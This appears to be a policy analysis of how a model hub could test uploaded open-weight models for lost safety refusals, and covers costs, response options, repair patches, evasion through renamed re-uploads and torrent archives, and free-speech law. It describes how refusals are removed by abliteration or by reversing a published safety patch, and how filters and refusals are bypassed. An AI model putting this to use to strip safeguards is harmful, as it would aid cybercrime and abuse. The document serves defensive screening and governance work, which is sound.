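Suppose people upload 10,000 models, of which 100 have seriously regressed. The test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. The hub gets 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

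The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common regression is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 models had regressed, the same test would produce 900 correct flags and 450 false ones, so 67% of flags would be correct. A hub would have to measure how common regression is before it could know how likely a flag is to be correct.

The hub could run a second test on the 585 flagged models. If that test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and only about 25 of the 495 false ones. About 77% of the confirmed flags will then be correct, but the hub will miss 19 of the 100 regressed models instead of 10.

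Independence means that a harmless model that failed the first test is no more likely than any other harmless model to fail the second. In practice, whatever caused the first mistake often causes another. Both judges may misgrade a fine-tune that answers every question with a single letter, and a model trained to write crime fiction may score badly on any set of prompts about crime. If 40% of the wrongly flagged models failed again, 198 false flags would remain and only 29% of the flags would be correct.

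Using a different judge helps only if the judges are reliable. Han and Takahashi's three judges labelled 275,966 answers and agreed unanimously on just 22.4% of them. Three judges guessing at random between two labels would agree 25% of the time, though these judges sometimes had more than two labels to choose from. When the researchers scored the same answers with one judge at a time, the choice of judge could turn an average gain in safety into a loss. A better second check would use new prompts and have a person read the answers that changed.

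### What a test costs

A rough estimate needs several assumptions:

- A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, has 80 gigabytes of memory and rents for $3 an hour. Prices vary, and the computing costs below rise or fall in proportion.
- The test uses SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests and XSTest's 250 harmless ones, five times each. That makes 3,450 answers. At 400 tokens each, the model writes 1.38 million tokens.
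- The hub has already tested the base and can reuse the results.
- The hub reads model files from its own storage at one gigabyte a second, and the software needs a few more minutes to start.
- The judge runs on one GPU. It reads 600 tokens per answer, at 20,000 tokens a second.
- A person needs an hour to review a flagged model, which costs $50.

| | 8 billion weights | 400 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
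| Size at 16 bits | 16 gigabytes | 800 gigabytes |
| GPUs needed | 1 | 16 |
| Loading and starting | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Assumed writing speed | 5,000 tokens a second | 2,000 tokens a second |
| Writing the answers | 4.6 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Cost of running the model | $0.33 | $25.20 |
| Cost of judging | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Total before human review | $0.42 | $25.29 |

Loading accounts for $16 of the large model's cost. If several adapters share a base, the hub can load the base once and test them one after another for a little over $9 each. Models that reason at length before answering cost more to test. At 4,000 tokens per answer, running the large model would cost $108 and the small one $2.40. A broader test would also cost more. Han and Takahashi's benchmarks contain 12,538 prompts, so asking each once would produce 3.6 times as many answers as this test.

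Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on the company's own figures. That is about 2,500 a day, slightly below the average of 2,800 over the year to July. If the hub tested 2,800 models a day and 1% of them were large, running the tests would cost about $1,900 a day. At the error rates in the example, the test would flag 164 models a day, and reviewing them would cost $8,200. The total would be about $3.7 million a year, more than four-fifths of it for reviewers' time.

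Reducing false flags therefore saves more than finding cheaper GPUs. Retesting the 164 flagged models would cost about $110. It would leave 30 for people to review if the two tests' mistakes are independent, or 78 if they overlap as much as in the 40% example. Either way, the hub would save more than $4,000 a day.

The estimate leaves out engineers' salaries and the cost of handling appeals. On the other hand, it treats every upload as a language model, although many are image, speech or search models that need a different test or none.

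### Which models people download

According to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, 85.6% of models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. On the assumptions above, testing all 2.96 million models and reviewing the flags would cost about $10.6 million. Doing the same for only the most popular 1.5%, or roughly 44,000 models, would cost about $160,000.

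Downloads are concentrated even among popular models. In a July 2026 snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models, the top 100 had 53.4% of the downloads and the top 500 had 79.1% (Friedman, *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*).

But a download doesn't always mean that someone is using the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of OPT-125M, an old model. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, download it automatically whenever they test their software. The study reduced this kind of overcounting by counting at most one download per user per day. Undercounting is harder to correct. As *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out, a company can download a model once, keep its own copy and serve it to any number of customers.

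The most popular models are also rarely the most dangerous. People and programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2 1.55 billion times in seven months, but it only converts text into numbers for uses such as search, so it has no refusals to lose. Among models of known size, those with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. An uncensored derivative of GLM-5.3 might have fewer downloads than thousands of models that could not help anyone attack a computer. A hub should rank only models that generate text or images, and it should test derivatives of the most capable base models no matter how few downloads those derivatives have.

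The training data can also help a hub decide which models to test first. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on several harmless datasets and tested it on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The original model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the requests. That rate rose to 1.7% after training on mathematics and to 85.6% after training on OpenHermes, a general collection of instructions. A hub might therefore test general-purpose fine-tunes before mathematical ones. It couldn't safely skip any subject, though, because the same data can affect models differently. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate to 33.8%, while Qwen2-7B's stayed below 1%.

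### When to run the test

Testing at upload is the only way to stop a dangerous model before anyone else has a copy. It is also the most expensive option, and it delays every upload to catch a few dangerous ones. The small model in the estimate would wait about ten minutes if a GPU were free, but a flagged model might wait days for a reviewer. The hub would also have to retest a model whenever its uploader replaced the weights.

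A download threshold would avoid most of that work. If the hub waited until a model had 200 downloads, and new uploads were downloaded as often as existing ones, it would test about 400 models a day instead of 2,800, and the cost would fall from about $10,000 a day to $1,450. But up to 200 people would already have the file. The hub would also need to specify how it counts downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in 2025, twice as many as theCUBE Research's percentages imply for 2026. Lifetime totals can't fall, so the two sources probably count differently.

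Likes might give an earlier warning than downloads. 华尔街见闻 reports that users tend to like models soon after release, while downloads go mainly to models that developers already rely on. Only one model was in the top 25 on both measures in 2026. A hub could test a model once it reached a set number of either likes or downloads.

The hub could also leave uploads alone and test a model only before running it or promoting it in search. This is easier to justify, because the uploader is asking the hub for computing power or a recommendation as well as storage. An uploader who wants only storage doesn't have to wait. However, anyone with a direct link could still download an untested model.

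These options work best together. The hub can compare the weights of every upload with known bases, which costs little, and immediately test the behaviour of derivatives of the few most capable bases. It can test other models once they become popular or someone wants the hub to run or promote them. Testing 28 very large models a day at $25 each costs about $700, which is modest for checking the uploads that could do the most damage.

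### Matching the response to the evidence

Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *H* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost to legitimate users if it is wrong. The response is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose gating a regressed model prevents three times as much harm as gating a harmless one causes. The hub should then gate a model when *p* is above 25%. If removing a regressed model prevents only as much harm as removing a harmless one causes, *p* has to be above 50% to justify removal. In the example, *p* is 15% after a single flag, which is too low for either action. It is 29% after two flags with overlapping errors, which is enough for gating, and 77% after two independent flags, which is enough for gating or removal.

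No one can measure *H* and *C* precisely, but the formula shows what should affect the decision. *H* covers only the harm that the response prevents, so it is small if the same model is available elsewhere. For a model that may help someone build a biological weapon, *H* could be so large that one flag justifies blocking downloads until a person has reviewed the model.

The responses below run from mildest to strongest.

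| Response | Effect | Cost to legitimate users | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | Users can compare models before choosing one | Small, if the score is accurate | Hugging Face shows malware scan results beside files |
| Warning label | Reaches users who would not look up a score | May put people off a harmless model | The "Not For All Audiences" tag |
| Lower search rank | Fewer people come across the model, but links still work | The uploader loses an audience | Hugging Face lists reduced visibility among its responses |
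| Gating | Deters casual users and records who has access | Users give contact details and may have to wait | GPT-4chan, before Hugging Face disabled it |
| No hosted inference | People need their own hardware or another host | Those without hardware lose a convenient way to use the model | Hugging Face kept GPT-4chan's browser version switched off |
| Removal | Stops new downloads from this hub | Researchers and products that rely on the model lose their source | The GLM-5.3 derivative removed in October 2026 |
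| Account suspension | Stops the uploader from publishing more under that name | May also take down the uploader's harmless models | AI developers have suspended users for breaking their terms |

Publishing the score is the best response when a model has lost safety by accident. The maker of a recipe model learns that the model no longer refuses harmful requests and can fix it, while a company looking for a customer-service model can choose another. But a published score also advertises openly uncensored models, because people who want one can sort by it. The hub could avoid this by showing the exact score only to the uploader and giving everyone else a general warning.

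Lowering a model's search rank is less drastic than removing it, but the uploader may never notice and so never object. The hub should therefore tell uploaders when it lowers a model's rank, even outside the EU, where the law generally requires this notice.

To gate an uncensored model effectively, the hub would have to approve users itself instead of leaving that to the uploader. It could check that they work for a security company, for example, but that would take more staff time. Asking people only to accept terms mostly deters those who don't want to give their names.

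Removed models often reappear elsewhere, as happened after Civitai banned models of real people, but removal still makes them harder to find, at least for a while. Suspending accounts could have a greater effect on uncensored models, since a few accounts supplied most of their downloads in 2025. But a suspended user can open a new account in minutes, and a prolific uploader may also maintain harmless models that many people use. A hub should suspend only people who keep uploading models they know it forbids.

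### What an inference host can do

Unlike a repository, an inference host can keep making decisions after people start using a model, and it can correct its mistakes. It can restore a model it wrongly blocked or stop all further use of one it wrongly allowed.

The host can filter the model's inputs, its outputs or both. Bouchaud and Semenzin found few Spaces that checked their output, and most of those used a program supplied with Stable Diffusion that looks for sexually explicit images and returns an error when it finds one. A host could apply such a check to every image model it runs without asking each uploader to add one.

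For text, a host could use Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta with 12 billion weights. Aliev and colleagues found that it missed 6.5% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set, 6.7% in a similar set, HEx-PHI, and 53.6% in BeaverTails. If a host put this filter in front of an uncensored model that complies with 80% of harmful requests, and the filter's misses were unrelated to which requests the model would refuse, users would get harmful answers to about 5% of requests like AdvBench's and 43% of requests like BeaverTails'. So a filter can make an uncensored model much safer to host, but it doesn't fully replace the refusals. It also adds to the running cost, because it has to process every request.

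A host can learn from its logs how people use a model. Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded requests to their own Spaces without collecting accounts or internet addresses, and a host could use similarly anonymous logs to decide which models need stronger filters. To withdraw access from an abusive user, however, the host has to know which account sent a request, and keeping such records exposes everyone else's private requests to staff, hackers and courts. The host could limit this risk by deleting most logs after a short time.

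These options let a host accept some models that a repository might reasonably restrict. For example, a host could offer an uncensored cyber model only to security companies it has vetted, and watch for attacks on targets they have no permission to test. Once those companies had downloaded the weights from a repository, the repository couldn't control who used the model or watch for such attacks.

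### Repairing a model

If a model lost its refusals by accident, its maker may want to restore them. Two methods published in 2026 try to do this without retraining the model.

HyperSafe adds a small second network beside the fine-tuned model. To build it, HyperSafe runs the model on 50 ordinary prompts from the model's own subject and averages the activations in each layer. Another network, trained in advance, turns these averages into the second network's weights in less than a minute. The second network is 3–4% as large as the model and uses the model's activations to score each new request from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

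Aliev and colleagues tested HyperSafe on fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, using 12 datasets excluded from HyperSafe's training. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and benchmark. HyperSafe brought it below 1% on every fine-tune. Average accuracy at the models' intended tasks fell by less than one percentage point, although one news classifier dropped from 94.1% to 90.6%.

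All these fine-tunes used harmless data, so the results don't show that HyperSafe can repair an abliterated model. It may work less well on one, because the side network depends on the model's activations, and Hurtado found that abliteration makes the activations for harmful and harmless requests more alike. The accuracy tests also don't show how often HyperSafe would refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

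Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter changes the weights instead. They give the safety-trained base harmful and harmless prompts and find the direction in which its average activations differ. Call this direction *v*, a column of numbers scaled to length one. For a matrix of weights *W*, the patch adds

Δ*W* = λ *v*(*v*ᵀ*W*).

The term in brackets measures how strongly *W* already writes along *v*, and λ sets how much to amplify that. In the experiments, λ was 0.2 for the smaller models and 0.4 for the larger ones. The result has rank one, so it fits in a very small adapter. Extracting the direction takes one to two minutes for a small model, and the same adapter works on any fine-tune of the same base model.

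The table gives the average change, in percentage points, after patching. A positive number in the last column means the models refused more harmless requests.

| Fine-tunes patched | Safety score | Refusing harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Eight from Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.1 |
| Four from Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +1.9 |
| Four from Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +4.4 |
| Four from Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +7.6 |

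The first group had lost 4.9 points of safety on average, so the patch more than made up the loss. For both larger bases, refusals of harmless requests rose more than safety did. Three of the Llama-3.2-1B fine-tunes also became worse overall, as measured by the average of safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability. One of them improved after the researchers replaced the harmless prompts used to find *v* with ordinary Alpaca instructions. A hub should therefore test a patched model again before recommending it.

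Anyone who has the weights can avoid both patches. HyperSafe leaves the model unchanged, so a user can run the model without the side network. The Safety Direction Adapter is a separate file that a user can leave out. Merging it into the weights wouldn't help much, because the user could subtract it or abliterate the merged model. Reversing the adapter's sign and setting λ to 1 removes everything that *W* writes along *v*, which is how abliteration works. Han and Takahashi therefore warn that people could use published patches to weaken refusals, and recommend releasing the patches in stages.

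An inference host can make a patch compulsory because users never receive the weights, whereas a repository can only offer it. Offering a patch could still help people who want a safe model and would otherwise download a damaged one. When a recipe model fails its test, the hub could send the maker a patch with the results and, if the maker agrees, make the patched version the default download.

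## What screening would miss

Some uploaders will try to evade a hub's screening by giving a model a false label or none at all, or by moving it to another host. Other people will download a model that passed and alter it on their own computers. A model may also misbehave only in situations that the test didn't include, and no set of prompts can rule this out. How much evasion matters depends on how hard it is and how many people can still get the model afterwards.

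### False and missing labels

An uploader can avoid a keyword search by renaming the model, which takes seconds. They can also avoid any licence check that relies on their word by not naming the base model. This omission won't look suspicious, because most models on Hugging Face don't name one.

Mislabeling a model doesn't change its weights, so it has little effect on screening that compares weights or runs the model. It mainly helps a model evade moderation based on user reports and keywords, which is most of the moderation Hugging Face does now.

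People find uncensored models by searching for words like "abliterated". An uploader who hides a model by leaving out such words loses most of those visitors, unless the uploader has another way to tell people where it is.

### From Civitai to Hugging Face

Users of Civitai, the hub for image-generation models, found such a way in 2025 after the site banned models of real people. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804, or 15%, were adapters made to reproduce a real person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025) found a similar number of such models across Civitai and Hugging Face, nearly all on Civitai, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times. The institute welcomed the ban in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* and expected Civitai to lose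 every model in the study as a result.

Civitai announced the ban in May and gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it deleted the models. Other users had begun organising on the chat service Discord earlier that month, when they heard that payment processors were pressing for changes. After the announcement, they hurried to copy the models to Hugging Face, and some shared a program that copied them in batches. 404 Media reported that by July the Discord channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding and re-uploading models.

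The copies had names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity returned nothing. But the people making the copies had built a website where anyone could look up a deleted model and get a link to its new location. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a spreadsheet listing the name, old address and hash of at least 50,000 models Civitai had deleted. The reporter entered this data into that website and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, which did not respond to his questions.

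About a tenth of the deleted models are known to have reappeared within two months. More must have survived, since the reporter could find only copies that the archive listed. Wagner and Cetinic point out that people may also have kept models on their own computers or passed them on privately.

Hugging Face could have found many of the copies itself, but nobody checked for re-uploads. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, and Hugging Face records hashes for the model files it stores. With the same spreadsheet, it could have searched for exact copies without running any models, then compared weights to find altered ones. Hubs could prevent a repeat by sharing the hashes of models they ban.

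More than a week after that report, Transformer found that the models were still up. It identified dozens explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, and at least one that sexualised a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Many of these had explicit file names, so even a keyword search would have found them. The model of the actress had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, since before Civitai announced the ban, so the ban did not cause the upload.

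Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed. By 24 July the company had removed only some of them. It left up a video model whose description mentioned a film released when the actress was 15. It also hadn't banned the most prolific uploaders, and a brief search turned up many more deepfake models from the same accounts. Just a few users had uploaded much of the archive, so Hugging Face could have covered far more of it by reviewing everything those accounts had posted.

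Civitai's advance notice was fair to the people who made the models, but also gave everyone else time to copy them. A hub could avoid this by stopping public downloads on the day it announces a ban, while letting the original uploaders retrieve their files.

### Torrent archives

Some archives share models through BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another's computers. These archives don't need another hub to host the files, and there is no central copy to delete. A model stays available as long as at least one person with a complete copy keeps sharing it.

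Pirate Face turns open models from Hugging Face into torrents that, its makers promise, "can never be taken down". Anyone can use it without an account, and it lists more than 669,000 eligible models. But few people seem to be sharing them. An illustration on its front page shows a removed model with 1,240 people sharing it, but none of the nine real models listed there as trending had more than nine. One of them, a 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model, had only one. For now the service also downloads files directly from Hugging Face, which makes it harder to notice how few people are sharing them.

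LibreAGI is smaller and concentrates on uncensored models. Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, likens the project to Noah's ark. Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, found 33 entries in its public catalogue on 30 November, 23 of them abliterated. Together they took up about 936 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, so keeping copies costs little. Members earn credit for sharing, at four times the basic rate if theirs is the only live copy.

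The LibreAGI mirror is so far a precaution, since Park found that every original listed in its catalogue was still on Hugging Face, ungated. The catalogue therefore doesn't contain the GLM-5.3 derivative that Hugging Face removed in October, and there is no good evidence that the removal prompted anyone to set up a mirror. Joining LibreAGI also requires an invitation or an application that its staff review, which would put off most casual users.

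Both archives take their models from Hugging Face. LibreAGI accepts only exact copies of files in a public repository there. Pirate Face requires a model to be on Hugging Face before anyone can submit it, although it plans to allow direct publishing. If Hugging Face blocks a model at upload, neither archive can currently take it. If Hugging Face removes the model a month later, an archive may already have a copy. This strengthens the case for testing derivatives of the most capable base models at upload.

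### Altering a model after download

Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published it. A hub that rejected every abliterated upload would still offer the base models, and its users could remove the refusal behavior themselves.

Making an uncensored model once took time and deep expertise, but it has recently become much easier, according to an NPR report carried by WNYC. Even for GLM-5.3, Anthropic estimated that it would cost an experienced team only about $1,200. Critics can therefore argue that screening is pointless because it stops only people who lack the skill to do much damage, while serious criminals make their own uncensored models.

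Screening would not stop serious criminals. They may not even need to alter GLM-5.3, because simple tricks got past its refusals most of the time in Anthropic's tests. Screening derivatives can't fix weak safeguards in the base model.

But many other people never remove safeguards themselves. Cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward distinguishes between what a determined criminal can do and what a hub offers everyone. He told Stokel-Walker that the uncensored models on Hugging Face are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, similarly worries that advanced abilities are now available to anyone "regardless of intent". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of such models don't outweigh the risks, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

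### How much difference friction makes

The download figures partly support Woodward. The openly uncensored models on Hugging Face in September 2025 came from 1,303 accounts and had 43.1 million downloads. Even if repeat and automatic downloads inflated that total a hundredfold, the models would still average more than 300 downloads per publishing account. Most people who use uncensored models evidently rely on someone else to make them.

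Cost is one reason. If one person spends $1,200 removing GLM-5.3's refusals and 1,000 people download the result, the work costs $1.20 per copy. Without the shared copy, each would have to pay for the edit, find someone who had done it, or settle for a smaller model.

These figures don't show what people would do if the finished models disappeared. Some people who download them could easily make their own but prefer not to bother. Others would move to a torrent archive. How much harm removal prevents depends on how many people give up and who they are.

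Suppose 1,000 people want an uncensored model for criminal purposes. Fifty are skilled, and each would do 20 times as much damage as each of the other 950. After the hub removes the model, all 50 skilled people make their own, while 60% of the rest give up. The number of criminals using such a model falls by 57%. If each unskilled person does one unit of damage, total damage falls from 1,950 units to 1,380. That is a 29% drop, which is still meaningful but only about half the drop in users.

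The balance changes as models improve, because a capable model can supply some of the skill its user lacks. Vonk reports that an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher was an expert, so the test doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. If beginners can come close, they will account for more of the possible damage, and keeping finished models away from them will prevent more harm. But a capable model could also help a beginner remove another model's safeguards.

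Even a temporary obstacle can help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. That head start lasted about five months. A hub could hardly delay a GLM-5.3 derivative that long, since altered versions appeared within days of the model's release. But a delay of a few weeks might give companies time to fix flaws they already know about.

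The Civitai ban could have provided better evidence on friction, but nobody seems to have published download figures for the copies on Hugging Face. The deleted models averaged about 440 downloads each. If the copies had far fewer over a similar period, that would suggest that generic names and a separate search site put most people off.

Some users will respond to restrictions by learning to make the material themselves. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes users doing this as the legal consequences of sharing sexual deepfakes grow. Each person who does so reduces the benefit of removing models, but their existence doesn't show how common they are.

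Hugging Face could measure the effect of friction by checking how downloads changed after it removed the GLM-5.3 derivative in October. If combined downloads of the same uploader's other abliterated GLM-5.3 and of similar models rose by about the number the removed model had been getting, the removal achieved almost nothing. A much smaller rise would suggest that many users gave up or went elsewhere, and searching the torrent archives could help show which.

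What a hub can achieve also depends on how concentrated the uploaders are. A few accounts supplied most downloads of openly uncensored models, but celebrity adapters came from a wider range of uploaders. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that the most prolific uploader had made 975 of them, less than 3% of the total, and that almost half of the uploaders had shared only one. Suspending the biggest accounts would have left most of those adapters on Civitai. It would have worked better against the re-uploads, because few people were responsible for them.

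### Makers with nothing to hide

Someone whose recipe model has accidentally lost its refusals has no reason to evade a test. If they neglected to name the base model, the hub can identify it from the weights. Once they see the result, they can repair the model or warn its users.

Screening these models can prevent harm even if the same files are available on other sites. A company looking for a customer-service model doesn't want one that helps with phishing, and it won't search a torrent archive for the version that failed a test.

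Makers who remove a model's refusals on purpose usually know what a test will find. Testing still helps a hub confirm what the model does, but most of the work after that is recognising copies of models it has removed and watching the accounts that keep posting them. The hub should judge this work by how far total use of these models falls. When makers weaken a model's safety by accident, the better measure is how many of them fix their models or add a warning.

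If a hub treats accidental and deliberate loss of safety alike, it may lead honest makers to avoid screening. Someone whose model drops in search ranking over an accidental regression has a reason not to name the base model next time, or to publish somewhere that doesn't test. The hub would then lose the uploaders who are easiest to help. To avoid this, it could treat a first failure as a fault to fix and penalize only people who re-upload a model it has already removed.

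## Free expression and the case for unrestricted models

Some people would object to screening even if the tests were always accurate. They think a hub shouldn't restrict a model because of the questions it answers, or that no single company should make that decision. Some of these objections apply only to removing models, while others also apply to labelling them.

### Whether weights are speech

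The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts have held that publishing a computer program can be speech. If publishing weights is speech too, a law that forced hubs to screen models before release would be hard to defend.

The argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to publish it, and the department refused. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Bernstein. The court reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. It expressly did not rule on object code, the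 ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so *Bernstein* has no legal force, though it is influential.

Two federal appeals court rulings suggest that the government may be able to restrict model weights even if they are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that encryption source code is protected speech. But because the export rules at issue were aimed at what the code did, the court applied a fairly lenient test, under which the government must still show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it.

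Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that these cases don't cover weights. A programmer can read a short program and understand it, but even an expert can't read a list of billions of numbers. People share weights mainly so that a computer can run them. Trevino and Nikolich also conclude in *Securing the Weights* (2026) that sharing weights is conduct rather than speech.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, disagrees. CDT (2024) concedes that people can't read weights directly and that this may matter to a court. But it argues that weights may be more expressive than encryption code, because they reflect a vast amount of human language and users can "read" them by running the model. It also reads *Corley* as protecting object code. However, the example in *Corley* was a novel written out in ones and zeros, which a patient reader could turn back into English,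 and nobody can decode weights that way.

The newest appeals ruling makes free-speech claims harder for uploaders. In February 2026, Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous Third Circuit panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, which dismissed a challenge to a New Jersey law against sharing files for 3D-printed guns. The court set out five factors for deciding when code deserves protection, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the court left room for code to be speech, but found that the plaintiffs had not offered enough facts to show that theirs was expressive. Under that approach, someone who uploads an abliterated model with no explanation would probably struggle to claim protection, but a researcher who publishes one alongside a paper about how refusals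 work would have a better case.

The ruling may not last. The court refused to rehear the case in April, but in August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code with further signs of expressiveness.

### The right to hear a model's answers

Uploaders may have a stronger argument based on users' rights. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even if its object code isn't speech, because the ban would stop people from playing the game. Restricting weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He replies that most people use models through online services and don't need the weights. This reply is weak for uncensored models, because commercial hosts offered almost none of them in 2025.

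The free-expression argument works only if people have a right to receive what a model produces, a question courts have not settled. In May 2025, a judge hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), TechFreedom calls that position contrary to law and logic. It also argues that the public has a constitutional right to receive information from AI. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that nobody communicates anything when a model produces text, so the output isn't protected speech.

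If model outputs are protected speech, laws based on lost refusals become especially vulnerable, because a refusal test judges a model by what it will say. A law against models that answer questions about extremism would directly target content, and American courts are most suspicious of such laws. Lawmakers could more plausibly defend a law against models that can build working exploits as a regulation of what the software does.

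Someone might also upload an abliterated model to protest what Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, calls censorship. Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment would apply to such a protest. The government could still restrict it for an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message, as long as the restriction was no broader than necessary.

### State orders and a hub's own rules

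None of these arguments gives an uploader a constitutional claim against Hugging Face, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

CDT expects courts to treat a government licence requirement for publishing weights as a prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. To have a chance of being upheld, the scheme would need clear criteria, deadlines for decisions and prompt review by a judge. Penalties imposed after publication are easier to defend.

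CDT also has doubts about compulsory scores. The government can often make companies disclose plain facts about their products. But requiring them to publish results on hate speech or election disinformation might pressure them to change their models' output. Requiring them to report how often a model produces working malware would be legally safer, especially if the results went only to a regulator.

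*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) suggests that a hub's own rules have more protection. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social networks could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts without a final ruling. But the majority said that selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed is expressive, and that a state can't interfere just to get a balance of views it prefers. A hub could make the same argument about which models it hosts.

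If an uploader persuaded a court that weights are speech, the hub's argument would also be stronger, because the hub would be choosing which speech to distribute. If weights are only tools, the hub is more like a shop, which can normally choose what to stock but which a legislature has more freedom to regulate.

Automating removal decisions may weaken the hub's claim. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company makes a protected choice when it leaves the decision to an AI system. A hub whose staff confirm each removal would have a stronger claim than one that lets a judge model remove uploads by itself.

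Government pressure on a hub can also be unconstitutional. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. A threat to punish Hugging Face unless it removed uncensored models might be coercion, but a letter asking how the company reviews models probably is not.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, compares restrictions on AI models to the old controls on encryption. EFF argues that keeping the best models from ordinary people weakens their rights without making them safer. EFF is objecting to government restrictions, so its argument supports keeping screening voluntary more than it opposes screening itself.

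### Proportionality in Europe

European courts focus more on whether a restriction is proportionate than on whether something counts as speech. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to limit expression if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". A court asks whether the measure works, whether a milder one would be enough, and whether the benefit justifies the burden.

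No leading European ruling addresses whether publishing model weights is expression. But the European Court of Human Rights has long protected the means of spreading information as well as the information itself. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), it found that Turkey violated freedom of expression by blocking all of Google Sites to stop access to one website. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice said that an automatic copyright filter would violate freedom of expression if it could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads.

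A law ordering hubs to block every model that failed a single safety test would have a legitimate aim, preventing cybercrime, and would probably prevent some. But if only 15% of flags were correct, as in the earlier example, most of the blocked models would be harmless. A warning or a second test would also be milder. The law would be much easier to justify if it covered only models that staff had confirmed could build attacks and rarely refused to do so.

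The EU's Digital Services Act also applies part of this test to a hub's own choices, requiring hosts to enforce their terms proportionately and with due regard for users' fundamental rights. An uploader in the EU could therefore complain that Hugging Face's response was excessive even if the model clearly broke the site's rules.

### Legitimate uses of uncensored models

According to 何, Weidmann says that most of the demand for models without safeguards comes from legitimate research. That may be true, but the report gives no figures. The forums that Lin and colleagues studied show that criminals also want these models, but don't show what share of users are criminals.

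Uncensored models have some clear legitimate uses. Alan Woodward worries about how freely hubs distribute them, but he accepts that security professionals can use them to investigate vulnerabilities. Safety researchers need them too. Hurtado could not have tested a detector for abliterated models without a collection of them. If hubs removed every such model, researchers would find it harder to check whether the screening tools work.

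Over-refusal also affects people with no interest in hacking or research. A novelist may want a murderer's threats to sound convincing. A content moderator may need help sorting abusive messages, and a nurse may need to know what dose of a common medicine is dangerous. Someone who can't safely talk to a local doctor about gay sex may rely on a model for basic health advice. People who have nobody else to ask lose the most from a refusal. Running a model on their own computer also lets them keep their questions private.

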